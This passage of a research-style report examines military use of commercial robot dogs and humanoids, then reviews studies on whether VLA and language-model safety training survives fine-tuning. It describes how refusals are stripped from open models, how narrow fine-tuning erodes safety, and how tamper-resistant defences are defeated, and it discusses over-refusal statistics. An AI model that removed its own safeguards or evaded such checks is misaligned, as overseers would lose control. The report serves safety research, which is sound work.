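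Appearance alone is weaker evidence than the name on the robot dog in Cambodia, because copies of popular robots are common. However, Unitree's response makes the identification more likely. If the company had believed the robot was an imitation, it would have had good reason to say so, but it talked about resellers instead. Most probably, someone in Russia bought a Go1 through a dealer, dressed it up and added a launcher.

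24/7 Wall St.'s *China’s Military Is Developing Robotic War Dogs* (2025) identifies the Russian robot as the M-81, a modified Unitree. It also suggests in passing that Ukraine uses modified Unitree dogs. The claim about the M-81 is probably correct, but the article states it with more certainty than the 2022 evidence supports. The claim about Ukraine would need a dated video, a named unit or a captured machine to count as a record of use in the war.

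There is little sign that armed dogs became important there. Martina wrote in August 2026 that walking robots were not yet widely deployed on battlefields. A month later, Baptista, also writing for Reuters, reported that robots were being used in the war to carry supplies and retrieve casualties, alongside semi-autonomous drones. Exhibitors at arms fairs want attention or customers, so a display is not evidence that the launcher could hit a target after the dog had crossed rough ground.

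### Tenders for robot dogs and humanoids

Procurement notices are often more useful than videos because an army has less reason to stage them. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that a PLA tender from November 2024 asked for robot dogs that could use AI to search for threats as a group and remove explosives. The tender doesn't establish that a supplier could deliver such dogs, and dogs that coordinate their own search are much harder to build than one dog with a remote control.

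An award notice is stronger evidence because it names a winner. CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The winners included 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one contract. State-owned companies and defence-linked research institutions made up eleven of the fifteen most frequent winners. This makes commercial robots harder to find in the records. If a defence institute wins a contract for a "reconnaissance robot" and builds it on a Unitree robot dog, the notice will name the institute as the winner.

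Humanoid robots appear in the records later than robot dogs. For the September 2026 report, Baptista and colleagues at Reuters reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other documents. In May 2025, the PLA issued a tender for one humanoid robot, including installation and training. Four months later, a procurement notice for a humanoid system for "intelligent perception and dexterous operation" listed a contact address at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA's leading research university. Reuters could not determine whether suppliers had filled either order, or with which robots.

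In the most revealing notice, from June 2026, the PLA set aside about $300,000 to collect and label recordings of how humanoids move, together with camera and radar readings and details of the ground they can cross. Few civilian datasets contain such data. The sum would pay for a modest research project but not a fleet of robots. Still, the notice suggests that the PLA means to train its own policies, because a buyer who only wanted to operate robots by remote control would have little use for labelled training data.

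NUDT researchers have also described how they might use the robots. A paper from August 2025 models an assault in which two teams of soldiers with six robots, which could be humanoids, dogs or vehicles, clear an occupied building floor by floor. The authors assumed equipment they expected to be available within five to ten years, and did not specify weapons, rules for opening fire or how the robots would deal with civilians. In June 2025, the university held a competition in which robots had to enter an area behind simulated enemy lines, map it and find targets.

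These documents show serious interest and some spending, but also that the plans are far ahead of the equipment. Reuters found no evidence that China had deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit. In a November commentary, Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that humanoids still had unresolved problems with movement, perception and intelligence. Rodney Brooks and other Western roboticists are also sceptical, and Wang, as a Chinese military researcher, has no obvious reason to understate his country's progress.

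### Who or what is in control?

A video of a moving robot is poor evidence of autonomy, because a robot controlled by a person can look autonomous. At a military event in Nanjing, the PLA presented a robot that copied the movements of a person wearing motion sensors, NextGen Defense reported. AI reportedly helped the robot match those movements, but the person decided what it did. Norinco, a state-owned arms company, markets its humanoid robot Fuxi for sentry duty and reconnaissance, and offers a remote-control system for it.

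A remotely operated Fuxi could still supply demonstrations for training a policy later, although no published record shows that Norinco uses it this way.

CCTV made a more specific claim about the Robot Wolf, saying it could "autonomously identify and aim at targets" while a person made the final decision to strike. This is technically credible, because programs that detect people in images are widely available and aiming a gun at a detected object is much simpler than folding laundry. But CCTV's description doesn't show how often the Wolf picks the wrong target, or whether a soldier had already selected the target in the film. The description would also fit a detector connected to a motorised mount, without any robot foundation model.

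Some videos of Chinese military robots don't show real machines. The German broadcaster DW found that a widely shared video of Chinese robot soldiers was AI-generated. In December 2025, the PLA released an AI-generated montage in which humanoids and robot dogs overwhelmed Taiwan's defences. Genuine footage may also leave out basic information. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), an official video from August, shows robot dogs and drones training with troops, but its caption doesn't name the makers or the software.

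Nvidia has confirmed that Unitree was an early adopter of the Jetson AGX Thor, the on-board computer on which Xu and colleagues timed 18 open VLAs. Some newer Unitree robots may therefore be able to run a VLA without a radio link, and an army could install one. However, the robot dogs in the 2024 and early 2025 footage predate the computer's launch in August 2025.

There is better evidence that the PLA wants civilian language models. CSET's researchers reviewed requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies. A developer could use one of these general-purpose models to plan a robot's mission, much as Scout AI did with an open model. The requests do not establish that anyone has connected the models to robot dogs, since an army could also use them to summarise and translate reports.

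Research papers could connect a particular VLA to a military laboratory much more directly, since roboticists normally name the open model and datasets they started from. The NUDT paper on storming a building instead describes a simulated battle with assumed equipment, and Baptista's report names no open VLA or dataset that PLA researchers have used. A paper that named one they had used would be strong evidence of experimentation with a civilian action model, but not of its use by an army unit.

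## Experiments on whether safety training survives fine-tuning

An army that fine-tunes a civilian robot model may undo the developer's safety training, deliberately or by accident. How likely this is depends on what "safety" means, because robotics researchers use the word for several different abilities.

Developers use *refusal training* to teach chat models to turn down harmful requests, and a robot model whose backbone had this training might inherit the refusals. A robot may also have a *physical-safety constraint*, a limit on its behaviour such as keeping a distance from people. Fine-tuning could weaken a limit that the policy has learned, but not one that a separate program imposes. Researchers also test a model's judgement about danger, for example whether it knows not to hand a child a cup of hot coffee. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks measure this judgement, mostly by asking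 the model questions.

A robot can have any of these abilities without the others. For example, a policy that keeps well away from people may still carry a bomb into a building, and a model that correctly answers every question about kitchen accidents may still knock over a pan.

### Why ordinary fine-tuning protects none of them

The imitation loss that Li and colleagues give depends only on the probability of the demonstrated actions, so it has no term for limits the model learned earlier.

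Suppose a civilian developer has taught a delivery robot to stay at least half a metre from people. When someone is standing beside its path, the policy gives a probability of 0.99 to steering around them and 0.01 to driving straight on. An army then fine-tunes the policy on recordings of its own drivers, who pass soldiers at a distance of 30 centimetres because the track is narrow. When the recorded driver goes straight on, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If training raises the probability of driving straight on to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. The loss has no term for the half-metre rule, so training does not penalise the policy for breaking it.

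If the army's recordings contain no people, the result is harder to predict, and the army would have to test the robot to find out. The loss then doesn't depend on whether the robot keeps its distance from people. But the policy uses many of the same parameters to avoid people and to steer, so adjusting them for steering in mud may also change how the robot behaves around people.

Fine-tuning on ordinary robot demonstrations may weaken a model's refusals and its judgement about danger, because the demonstrations contain neither a robot declining a task nor written answers about hazards. *Actions as Language* (2025) describes how VLAs lose some of their backbone's general knowledge when developers train them on narrow robot data. The most common effective remedy is to keep mixing other material, such as questions about pictures, into the training. Developers could mix in safety examples in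 the same way, but only if they wanted to keep the safety behaviour.

### Putting the limit into the training

Developers can also make the limit part of the training objective. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy practises a task and earns a reward for success. Every violation of a safety rule adds to a separate total, the cost. The training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a limit $b$:

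$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le b$$

Here $J_r$ is the expected total reward and $c(s_t, a_t)$ is the cost of taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less.

For the delivery robot, the cost could be 1 at every moment it is within half a metre of a person and 0 otherwise. Suppose the robot makes ten decisions a second and meets someone in a corridor. If it squeezes past, the trip takes 40 seconds and the robot is too close for 20 of these moments, so the cost is 20. If it takes a detour, the trip takes 60 seconds and the cost is 0. A policy trained only for speed always squeezes past. Ignoring $\gamma$, a limit of 6 on the average cost per trip allows the policy to squeeze past on at most 30 percent of trips, because 0.3 × 20 = 6.

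To find such a policy, the training program gives the cost a weight $\lambda$ and adjusts the weight as it goes:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[-J_r(\theta) + \lambda\,(J_c(\theta) - b)\right]$$

Zhang and colleagues leave out $b$ when they print this formula. Without $b$, any cost above zero would push $\lambda$ up indefinitely. While the cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises and safety gets more weight. If the reward is the negative of the travel time in seconds, squeezing past is worth −40 − 20$\lambda$ and the detour is worth −60, so the robot switches to the detour once $\lambda$ exceeds 1.

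A weakness of the method is that its limit applies to an average, so the robot in the corridor example could squeeze past on three trips in ten and still satisfy it. *ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises SafeVLA for this "soft" enforcement, and adds that such training tends to oscillate and depends heavily on its settings.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulated homes. The robot received penalties for getting stuck in corners, hitting things that had gone out of view, damaging fragile objects, knocking down unstable ones and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. None of these penalties was for getting too close to people. The team compared the result with FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes a policy for task success alone.

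| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Average cost, FLaRe | Average cost, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.1 | 0.4 |
| Find and pick up an object | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.4 | 8.1 |

SafeVLA's total safety cost across the three tasks was 83.6 percent lower than FLaRe's, and its robot succeeded slightly more often. The gap was wider on tasks that the team had made nearly impossible. FLaRe's cost averaged 71.7 on these tasks, often because its robot collided with things repeatedly, while SafeVLA's averaged 2.2.

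The results do not show that training for task success always makes a robot more dangerous. The policy that Zhang and colleagues started from, which had learned by imitation, had a safety cost about 9 percent higher than FLaRe's at finding an object and about 45 percent higher at picking one up. On the hardest task its cost was only about a third of FLaRe's, but it succeeded in just 14 percent of trials, and a robot that seldom gets far has fewer chances to break things.

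Whoever trains or retrains the policy chooses the limit. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20 percent of FLaRe's cost, and when they tried stricter and looser limits on the object-finding task, the robot's actual cost fell and rose accordingly. A 60-second trip contains 600 moments, so with a limit of 600 the half-metre rule would have no effect. An army could also shorten the distance, count only its own soldiers as people, or drop the cost and fine-tune by imitation. Some researchers are trying to build models that resist such changes, but SafeVLA was designed to instil a limit and includes nothing to prevent its later removal.

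A learned limit may also weaken without retraining. When the team changed the colours in the simulated homes, the cost on the hardest task rose from less than 9 to 15.3. In a separate test, a policy trained only in simple one-room scenes without the hazards had nearly three times the cost of the full version on the object-finding task. The limit therefore depends on training in situations like those the robot later meets, and a bombed street differs from a furnished flat in much more than colour.

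SafeVLA's main experiments stop after training the policy under safety constraints. The obvious next test is to fine-tune that policy on a new task without the constraints and count its safety violations again.

### Language models lose refusals easily

Most of the direct evidence that further training removes safety behaviour comes from language models. The best-known early result came from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that as few as ten examples written for the purpose were enough to break a model's safety training, and that even harmless training data could weaken it.

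The finding about harmless data is more relevant to the accidental loss of safety training, because an army's recordings of supply runs would not resemble harmful chats. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) gives a likely mechanism, which is that safe behaviour depends on certain parameters, and training on a new task can disturb them even if the task has nothing to do with safety.

Gulati and Raval ran a similar experiment on a vision-language model, the type of model from which developers build VLAs. They took Gemma3-4B, a safety-trained Google model with four billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 1,500 examples in which someone asks about a photograph of a face and gets a racist answer. They then asked it unrelated questions, 250 with pictures and 150 without. Another AI model scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the most harmful of three answers to each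 question.

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 1.4 on the questions with pictures. Afterwards it scored 70.7 on those questions and 41.2 on the questions without pictures. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples had worsened the model's behaviour on subjects the examples didn't cover.

Gulati and Raval used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and varied the size of that set. With the smallest set, the model still scored 39.1 on questions with pictures but only 1.2 on questions without them. A developer who tested that model only with written questions would have found almost nothing wrong, which matters for robots because they work from camera images all the time.

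Repairing the model was harder than damaging it. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples lowered the score from 70.7 to 40.8, while adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran lowered it to 50.4 at best.

These figures come from one small model tested without a robot, and scoring only the worst of three answers overstates the damage in a typical answer. The researchers also report that mixing 10 percent harmful data into the training produced a score of 39.12, with a margin of 1.51. They report the same score and margin for the smallest all-harmful LoRA training set. The match could be chance, but a copying error seems more likely, so the 10 percent result needs confirmation.

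The study is better evidence about the effects of fine-tuning on contaminated or hostile data than on an army's driving recordings. The evidence that fine-tuning could accidentally remove a robot backbone's safety training still comes mainly from text models.

Deliberate removal of refusals is much better documented. According to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models in May 2026 whose refusals users had removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The process can take a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The count probably includes many versions of the same few models, and it doesn't show who downloads them or whether any run on robots. But it does show that users can remove an open model's refusals if they want to. Scout AI's planning model is a military example.

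### Do robot models inherit refusals?

Chat models can refuse a request in text, but most VLAs output only movements. Even if the backbone detects a harmful request, the policy has no obvious way to refuse it.

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, tested whether the purpose of a task affects how a VLA behaves. They used five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl, and added a reason to each instruction without changing the task. In one case the reason was to make a dog sick. Some versions only implied the harm, some stated it as a fact and some announced it outright. Each had a harmless counterpart of similar length.

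π0.5 completed the task in 97.1 percent of runs with a harmless reason. With a harmful reason it completed 95.4, 96.6 and 95.4 percent, from the most indirect wording to the bluntest. Each figure comes from 175 runs, so differences this small could easily be chance. The robot did what the instruction asked, whatever the purpose.

The other model, OpenVLA-OFT, never carried out a harmful request, but it also failed in every run with a harmless reason, 560 failed runs in all. It completed the bare task 19 times out of 20, but it had been fine-tuned on a single fixed sentence per task and could not handle the extra words. A tester who tried only harmful requests would have mistaken these failures for refusals.

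Karne and Balaji also tested whether a simple classifier could detect harmful instructions from each model's internal signals. They measured how often it ranked a harmful instruction above a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier was almost perfect on the language and vision-language models, before robot training. On π0.5, its score was lower than on those models by 0.20 when the harm was implied, but by only 0.03 when it was stated outright. On OpenVLA-OFT, the score was lower by 0.27 for implied harm and 0.14 for stated harm.

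Robot training therefore seems to make a harmful purpose harder to detect inside the model, especially when the wording is subtle. The information may still be there in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect. Both VLAs had also been fine-tuned on the same narrow benchmark, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of robot training in general from that of this last stage.

None of this shows that robot training erased a refusal. The version of PaliGemma behind π0.5 is a pretrained model meant for further training, and a chat assistant's refusals usually come from a later stage, so this version may never have learned to refuse. A proper test would start from a backbone that reliably refuses certain requests, turn it into a VLA and repeat the requests, both in words and as robot tasks. Whether refusals were erased or never existed makes little difference to an army that downloads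 π0.5 today, because the model does not refuse in either case.

### Dangerous scenes and safe demonstrations

In those kitchen tasks, only the stated reason was harmful. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots are more careful when the danger is visible. It used pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movements but only one of which is dangerous, such as placing a power bank on a tray or on a stove. If a robot can do the safe version but declines the dangerous one, it has probably recognised the danger. Failing at both versions is not evidence that it did.

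The team fine-tuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks. This training included no dangerous instructions, yet as the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the dangerous ones. By the end, π0 completed 36 percent of the safe tasks and 33 percent of the dangerous ones in simulation.

On a real Franka arm, π0 succeeded in 46.0 percent of trials with safe instructions and 39.6 percent with dangerous ones. In a task where the robot hands something to a baby, represented by a soft mannequin, it succeeded 89 percent of the time when the handover was safe and 82 percent when it was unsafe.

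Completion rates overstate how careful the robots were. In simulation, π0 reached the point just before the harm in 61 percent of the dangerous tasks, nearly twice as often as it finished them. Most of the difference probably comes from clumsiness, such as dropping an object at the last moment.

Chen and colleagues call the joint rise in safe and dangerous success "hazard amplification". The experiment is good evidence that skill spreads to dangerous uses without any accompanying caution. Early in training, however, the models could rarely do either version of a task, so the experiment doesn't show that they had been cautious before or that fine-tuning made them less so, despite what the name suggests.

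The result matters for civilian developers as well as armies. A robot trained only on harmless household chores learns general skills that can also be used to do harm, which its developer may not realize. For example, the skill of placing objects also applies to placing an explosive charge against a door.

### Teaching a robot to decline

Robots can learn to decline dangerous instructions from demonstrations of refusal. Chen and colleagues generated demonstrations in which the robot receives a dangerous instruction, moves towards the objects and then returns to its resting position without finishing the task. They mixed these in equal numbers with the safe demonstrations. On the real arm, the retrained π0 completed 2 of 500 dangerous trials, compared with 198 of 500 without the added demonstrations. Its success rate on safe instructions hardly changed (47.4 percent, compared with 46.0 percent).

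This is the strongest evidence that a VLA can refuse a task through its movements. It is less clear how well the model understands the reason for refusing. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs of tasks that looked and sounded alike, so the model had probably learned to recognise certain objects and words more than danger itself.

How a robot should refuse a task also depends on what it is doing at the time. In an example from *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026), the forbidden task is to place a wine bottle on a rack. Letting go would break it, so the method teaches the robot to keep holding the bottle. The paper also notes that VLAs may act even on meaningless instructions, another sign that they do not default to inaction.

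π0 learned to decline in the same way that it learned everything else, by imitating demonstrations. If an army fine-tuned the model on a thousand recordings in which the robot always carries on, nothing in the loss would preserve the refusals. However, Chen and colleagues compared versions trained with and without refusals, and did not retrain the cautious version afterwards. The conclusion that an army's fine-tuning would erase a robot's learned refusals therefore rests on the form of the loss and on analogy with language models.

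The analogy is reasonable because a VLA is largely a language model with a different output, and developers train both by making the outputs in the training examples more probable. Fine-tuning may still affect the two differently. Li and colleagues note that developers usually freeze or only lightly adjust the part of a VLA that processes images. A robot might therefore still recognise a hazard after it has stopped reacting to it, and a developer might need few new examples to restore the reaction.

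Moving π0 to a new robot body could remove its learned refusal, even if the army adapting it wanted to keep it. π0 learned to refuse by moving an arm back to its resting position, which has no equivalent on a tracked vehicle. To use the model on such a vehicle, the army would have to train new outputs.

In their survey, Li and colleagues list constrained training and removing unwanted behaviour after training among the available defences, but they consider safety-aware training and safety during continuous learning open problems. Other researchers have shown that outsiders can make robot models misbehave by manipulating instructions, images or training data.

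### ASIMOV and judgement about danger

Whether an instruction is dangerous can depend on the setting. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) gives the example of a robot told to grasp a chainsaw and cut off a table leg. A construction robot demolishing a wooden structure should probably do it, but a robot butler clearing the dining table should not. In the paper's benchmark, the original ASIMOV, a model reads or sees a situation and judges whether an instruction is undesirable. Many of the situations come from hospital reports of real injuries.

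They also tested constitutions, which are sets of written rules placed at the start of the model's prompt. With the best constitution, the model agreed with human judgements 84.3 percent of the time. The team does not recommend one constitution for everyone, because rules have to fit different legal, cultural and administrative settings. An army would presumably write its own, which it could install by replacing a text file, without any retraining.

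The follow-up, ASIMOV-2.0, is harder. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested the leading general models of September 2025 on written accident scenarios, short videos, and pictures paired with a rule. Under one rule, the robot must use two arms for anything between 10 and 20 kilograms and may not lift anything heavier. The model then has to point to the objects the robot may handle.

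The three best models identified the likely type of injury in written scenarios 92.3 percent of the time on average. They were less good at judging whether a proposed action would make things better or worse, with top scores of about 74 percent. Every family of models was less accurate at recognising danger in video than in text, and GPT-5's accuracy was 40 percent lower. When given pictures with rules, the models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. Smaller models generally did worse than large ones, which is a problem for robots that have to carry their own computers.

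Newer models have probably improved on these scores. Parada describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, the reasoning model Google DeepMind released in July 2026, as the company's safest so far at following safety constraints and noticing people nearby. It can stop the robot if someone comes too close. The announcement includes no figures.

One comparison comes close to testing whether judgement survives specialisation for robots. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general model, and Gemini Robotics-ER, the version adapted to reason about robots, performed similarly on ASIMOV questions. Google DeepMind took this as some initial assurance that the safety standards of its other models carry over. But the company had included ASIMOV-type examples in the further training, so the result shows that judgement can survive when the developer works to keep it, not that it would survive if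 an army trained the model on driving data alone. The comparison is also limited to a model that answers questions and makes plans, while another model controls the robot's movements.

A model that answers safety questions correctly may still act unsafely. Chen and colleagues used a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, to judge their scenes. It missed every case in which the robot would destroy someone's property, but it recognised every electrical, fire and privacy hazard. The VLAs still carried out tasks that posed these hazards. Qwen3-VL-32B is not the backbone of those VLAs, so the comparison does not establish that they could recognise the hazards themselves, but Chen and colleagues suspect that training on actions can suppress or bypass a backbone's knowledge of danger.

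In Google DeepMind's newer design, the reasoning model that supervises the VLA decides whether to refuse. Parada says that a new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures whether this model refuses unsafe tool calls. This design avoids the problem that a VLA cannot speak, but another developer could leave the reasoning model out. With open models, an army could use the VLA alone or combine it with one of the thousands of general models that no longer refuse anything.

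### When civilian caution gets in the way

Some civilian safety behaviour that an army would rather remove may survive fine-tuning. Refusal training is imprecise even for civilian use, and WYSU mentions chatbot users complaining that innocuous requests were refused. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Steering to Say No* that vision-language models refuse both too much and too little because developers apply the same policy to every user, and propose a refusal setting that can be adapted to the user's needs. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning made a language model reject harmless questions.

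None of these studies measured refusals of military requests. The problem is probably worse for soldiers, because they routinely deal with explosives, weapons and injuries, which refusal training teaches models to avoid. Suppose a bomb-disposal team asks a general model to plan how a robot should move an unexploded shell away from a road. A refusal could delay the team in a dangerous place. An unpredictable model would be worse, because a team that got a plan in training might get a refusal in the field after wording the request slightly differently.

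Tests on robot scenes give some evidence of excessive caution. When Qwen3-VL-32B judged the simulated household tasks in *HazardArena*, it wrongly flagged a third of the safe scenes in the fire category and 22 percent of those in the harm-to-people category. A military robot would encounter fire and injured people far more often, so a judge with the same error rates would frequently interrupt it.

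A physical limit that always keeps a robot half a metre from people also prevents it from lifting a wounded soldier onto a stretcher. An army would have good reason to change that limit even if it did not want a more dangerous robot. With constrained training, its developers could stop penalising slow contact with a casualty while still penalising contact with anyone else. This takes more work than removing the limit, because someone has to write the exception, simulate casualties and check that the robot can tell a wounded soldier from one who is resting.

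Removing every refusal from a planning model is also the easy solution, but it has a drawback for the army. Some refusals would be useful to a commander, such as refusing to fire at people who are surrendering or to send a vehicle across a bridge that cannot carry it. A general model with its refusals removed may still identify such problems if asked, but its developers would have to test this, preferably with orders written by soldiers, some of them deliberately bad.

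## Safeguards meant to survive modification

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that stay in place when someone retrains a model or takes a robot apart. Developers can add them through the way they train the model or the data they choose, or put them on their own servers or in the robot's electronics. Any of these safeguards would be hard to maintain against an army, which owns the robot, may have the model's weights, employs engineers, and can keep trying until something works.

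### Rehearsing the attack in training

In ordinary safety training, developers judge the model they are about to release. In *tamper-resistant training*, they judge the model an attacker would end up with. They fine-tune a copy as an attacker would, measure how much of the unwanted ability has returned, and adjust the original so that the same attack would recover less. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a version called TAR with this objective:

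$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{TR}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\left[L_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\right] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

$\text{attack}(\theta)$ stands for the model's parameters after a simulated attack. $L_{TR}$ is high when the attack has restored the unwanted ability, $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model has lost useful abilities, and the two weights $\lambda$ set the balance between these terms.

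When the team designed $L_{TR}$ to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, the model learned to make it very high for the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. An $L_{TR}$ that made the model uncertain, so that it spread its probability over many possible next words, worked better. By the end of training, this version blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish.

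The team tested TAR on an eight-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3. The table gives scores on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 percent. RMU is an older method that scrambles a trained model's knowledge of a topic.

| Safeguard | General knowledge | Biosecurity, before attacks | Biosecurity, average after 26 fine-tuning attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
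| RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

TAR held up far better than RMU, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by 12.6 points. It was much less effective at protecting refusals, which are closer to what a robot developer would want to preserve. After fine-tuning, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 72.5 percent for a model with ordinary refusal training.

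Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) soon found this protection fragile. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they reran the original attacks on TAR and on a similar defence, RepNoise. Both defences failed in some runs when the researchers simply shuffled the training examples and repeated the attack a few times. Small changes to the attack's settings or to the wording of the test prompts also weakened them. An army needs only one successful run, so a defence that holds on average would do little to stop it.

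In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, with 40 trials to find good settings for each attack. Five of the models had extra defences, including TAR. On every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 without lowering the model's general test score by more than 10 percent. They also cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences resist thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defences resist several hundred.

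All these experiments used language models. Li and colleagues' survey lists ten training-time defences for robot policies, including SafeVLA and VLA-Forget, a method for removing unwanted behaviour from a trained VLA. As described, these defences make a policy safer but are not designed to stop a determined owner from retraining it.

Tamper-resistant training also suits robot models poorly. It requires the developer to know roughly what data an attacker will use. In biosecurity, that data is scientific text on a narrow subject. But an army adapting a delivery robot would use recordings of driving over rough ground, much like those a farm or mining company would use. A model that resisted such training would be useless to civilian customers, who chose a foundation model because it adapts quickly.

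### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

If a model has never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on text with material about dangerous biology removed. The stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The models did as well on unrelated subjects as one trained on unfiltered text.

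The models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered knowledge, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of a topic. Filtering should therefore protect well against accidental loss of the safeguard.

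It is less impressive as protection against an army. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $136 to rent at four dollars an hour each. An attacker who has got that far can easily continue. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material their tests drew on cost more than $200,000 to produce.

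A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but all the defences failed when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied text in the prompt.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) later made filtering more precise by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was so poor at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. These figures measure how much the model failed to learn in pretraining, not how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore the knowledge. In a fine-tuning attack, the filtered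 models were ten times as robust as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

Precision matters because crude filters also discard useful data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that one existing filter catches 98 percent of the unwanted material, but only 44 percent of what it removes is unwanted.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. In a model with about one billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical papers (2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million). The larger amount is roughly 1.5 million words, which any army could collect in a day.

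The advantage of filtering is also disputed. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in short fine-tuning runs, a change to the Deep Ignorance models that takes little compute could erase or even reverse that advantage.

### Could a robot dataset leave out aiming?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Most robot skills are closer to the general kind. A robot aims a weapon by finding the target in its camera image and turning until the weapon points at it, and it uses the same skill to point a camera at a crack, a hose at a fire or a drill at a mark on a wall. Carrying a box of shells requires the same movements as carrying a box of tiles. A developer who removed everything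 that resembles aiming or carrying would therefore lose most of the skills that make the model commercially useful.

*HazardArena*, by Chen and colleagues, comes close to directly testing whether leaving dangerous demonstrations out of training keeps a model from learning dangerous tasks. π0 was trained only on safe demonstrations, but it learned dangerous tasks almost as well as safe ones. Leaving out whole skills has more effect, as O'Neill and colleagues found when they left one robot arm's recordings out of RT-2-X's training. However, a few dozen new demonstrations may be enough to teach a model a missing skill.

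Filtering might work better on the backbone or on a separate planning model, which may have learned precise facts about weapons, such as how to recognise a particular tank or how a fuse works. But armies have plenty of such data because they own the weapons, write the manuals and film the exercises. The shortage that might stop a would-be bioterrorist would hardly affect them. They could also supply a photograph of the target in the prompt. And filtering would remove knowledge that a civilian mine-clearing robot needs.

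### Hosted and on-device models

If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, customers have no copy to modify. It can also read requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. Google DeepMind offers some robot models this way and others that run on the robot itself.

Google DeepMind (2026) offers its reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, through an online interface with terms of use. It has restricted the VLA Gemini Robotics 1.5 to partners in a private preview. The on-device models give their owners much more independence. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) introduced the first Google VLA that outside developers could fine-tune. The model runs without a network and can learn a new task from as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations. Google DeepMind originally trained it only for the ALOHA robot, then adapted it to a pair of Franka arms and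 the Apollo humanoid.

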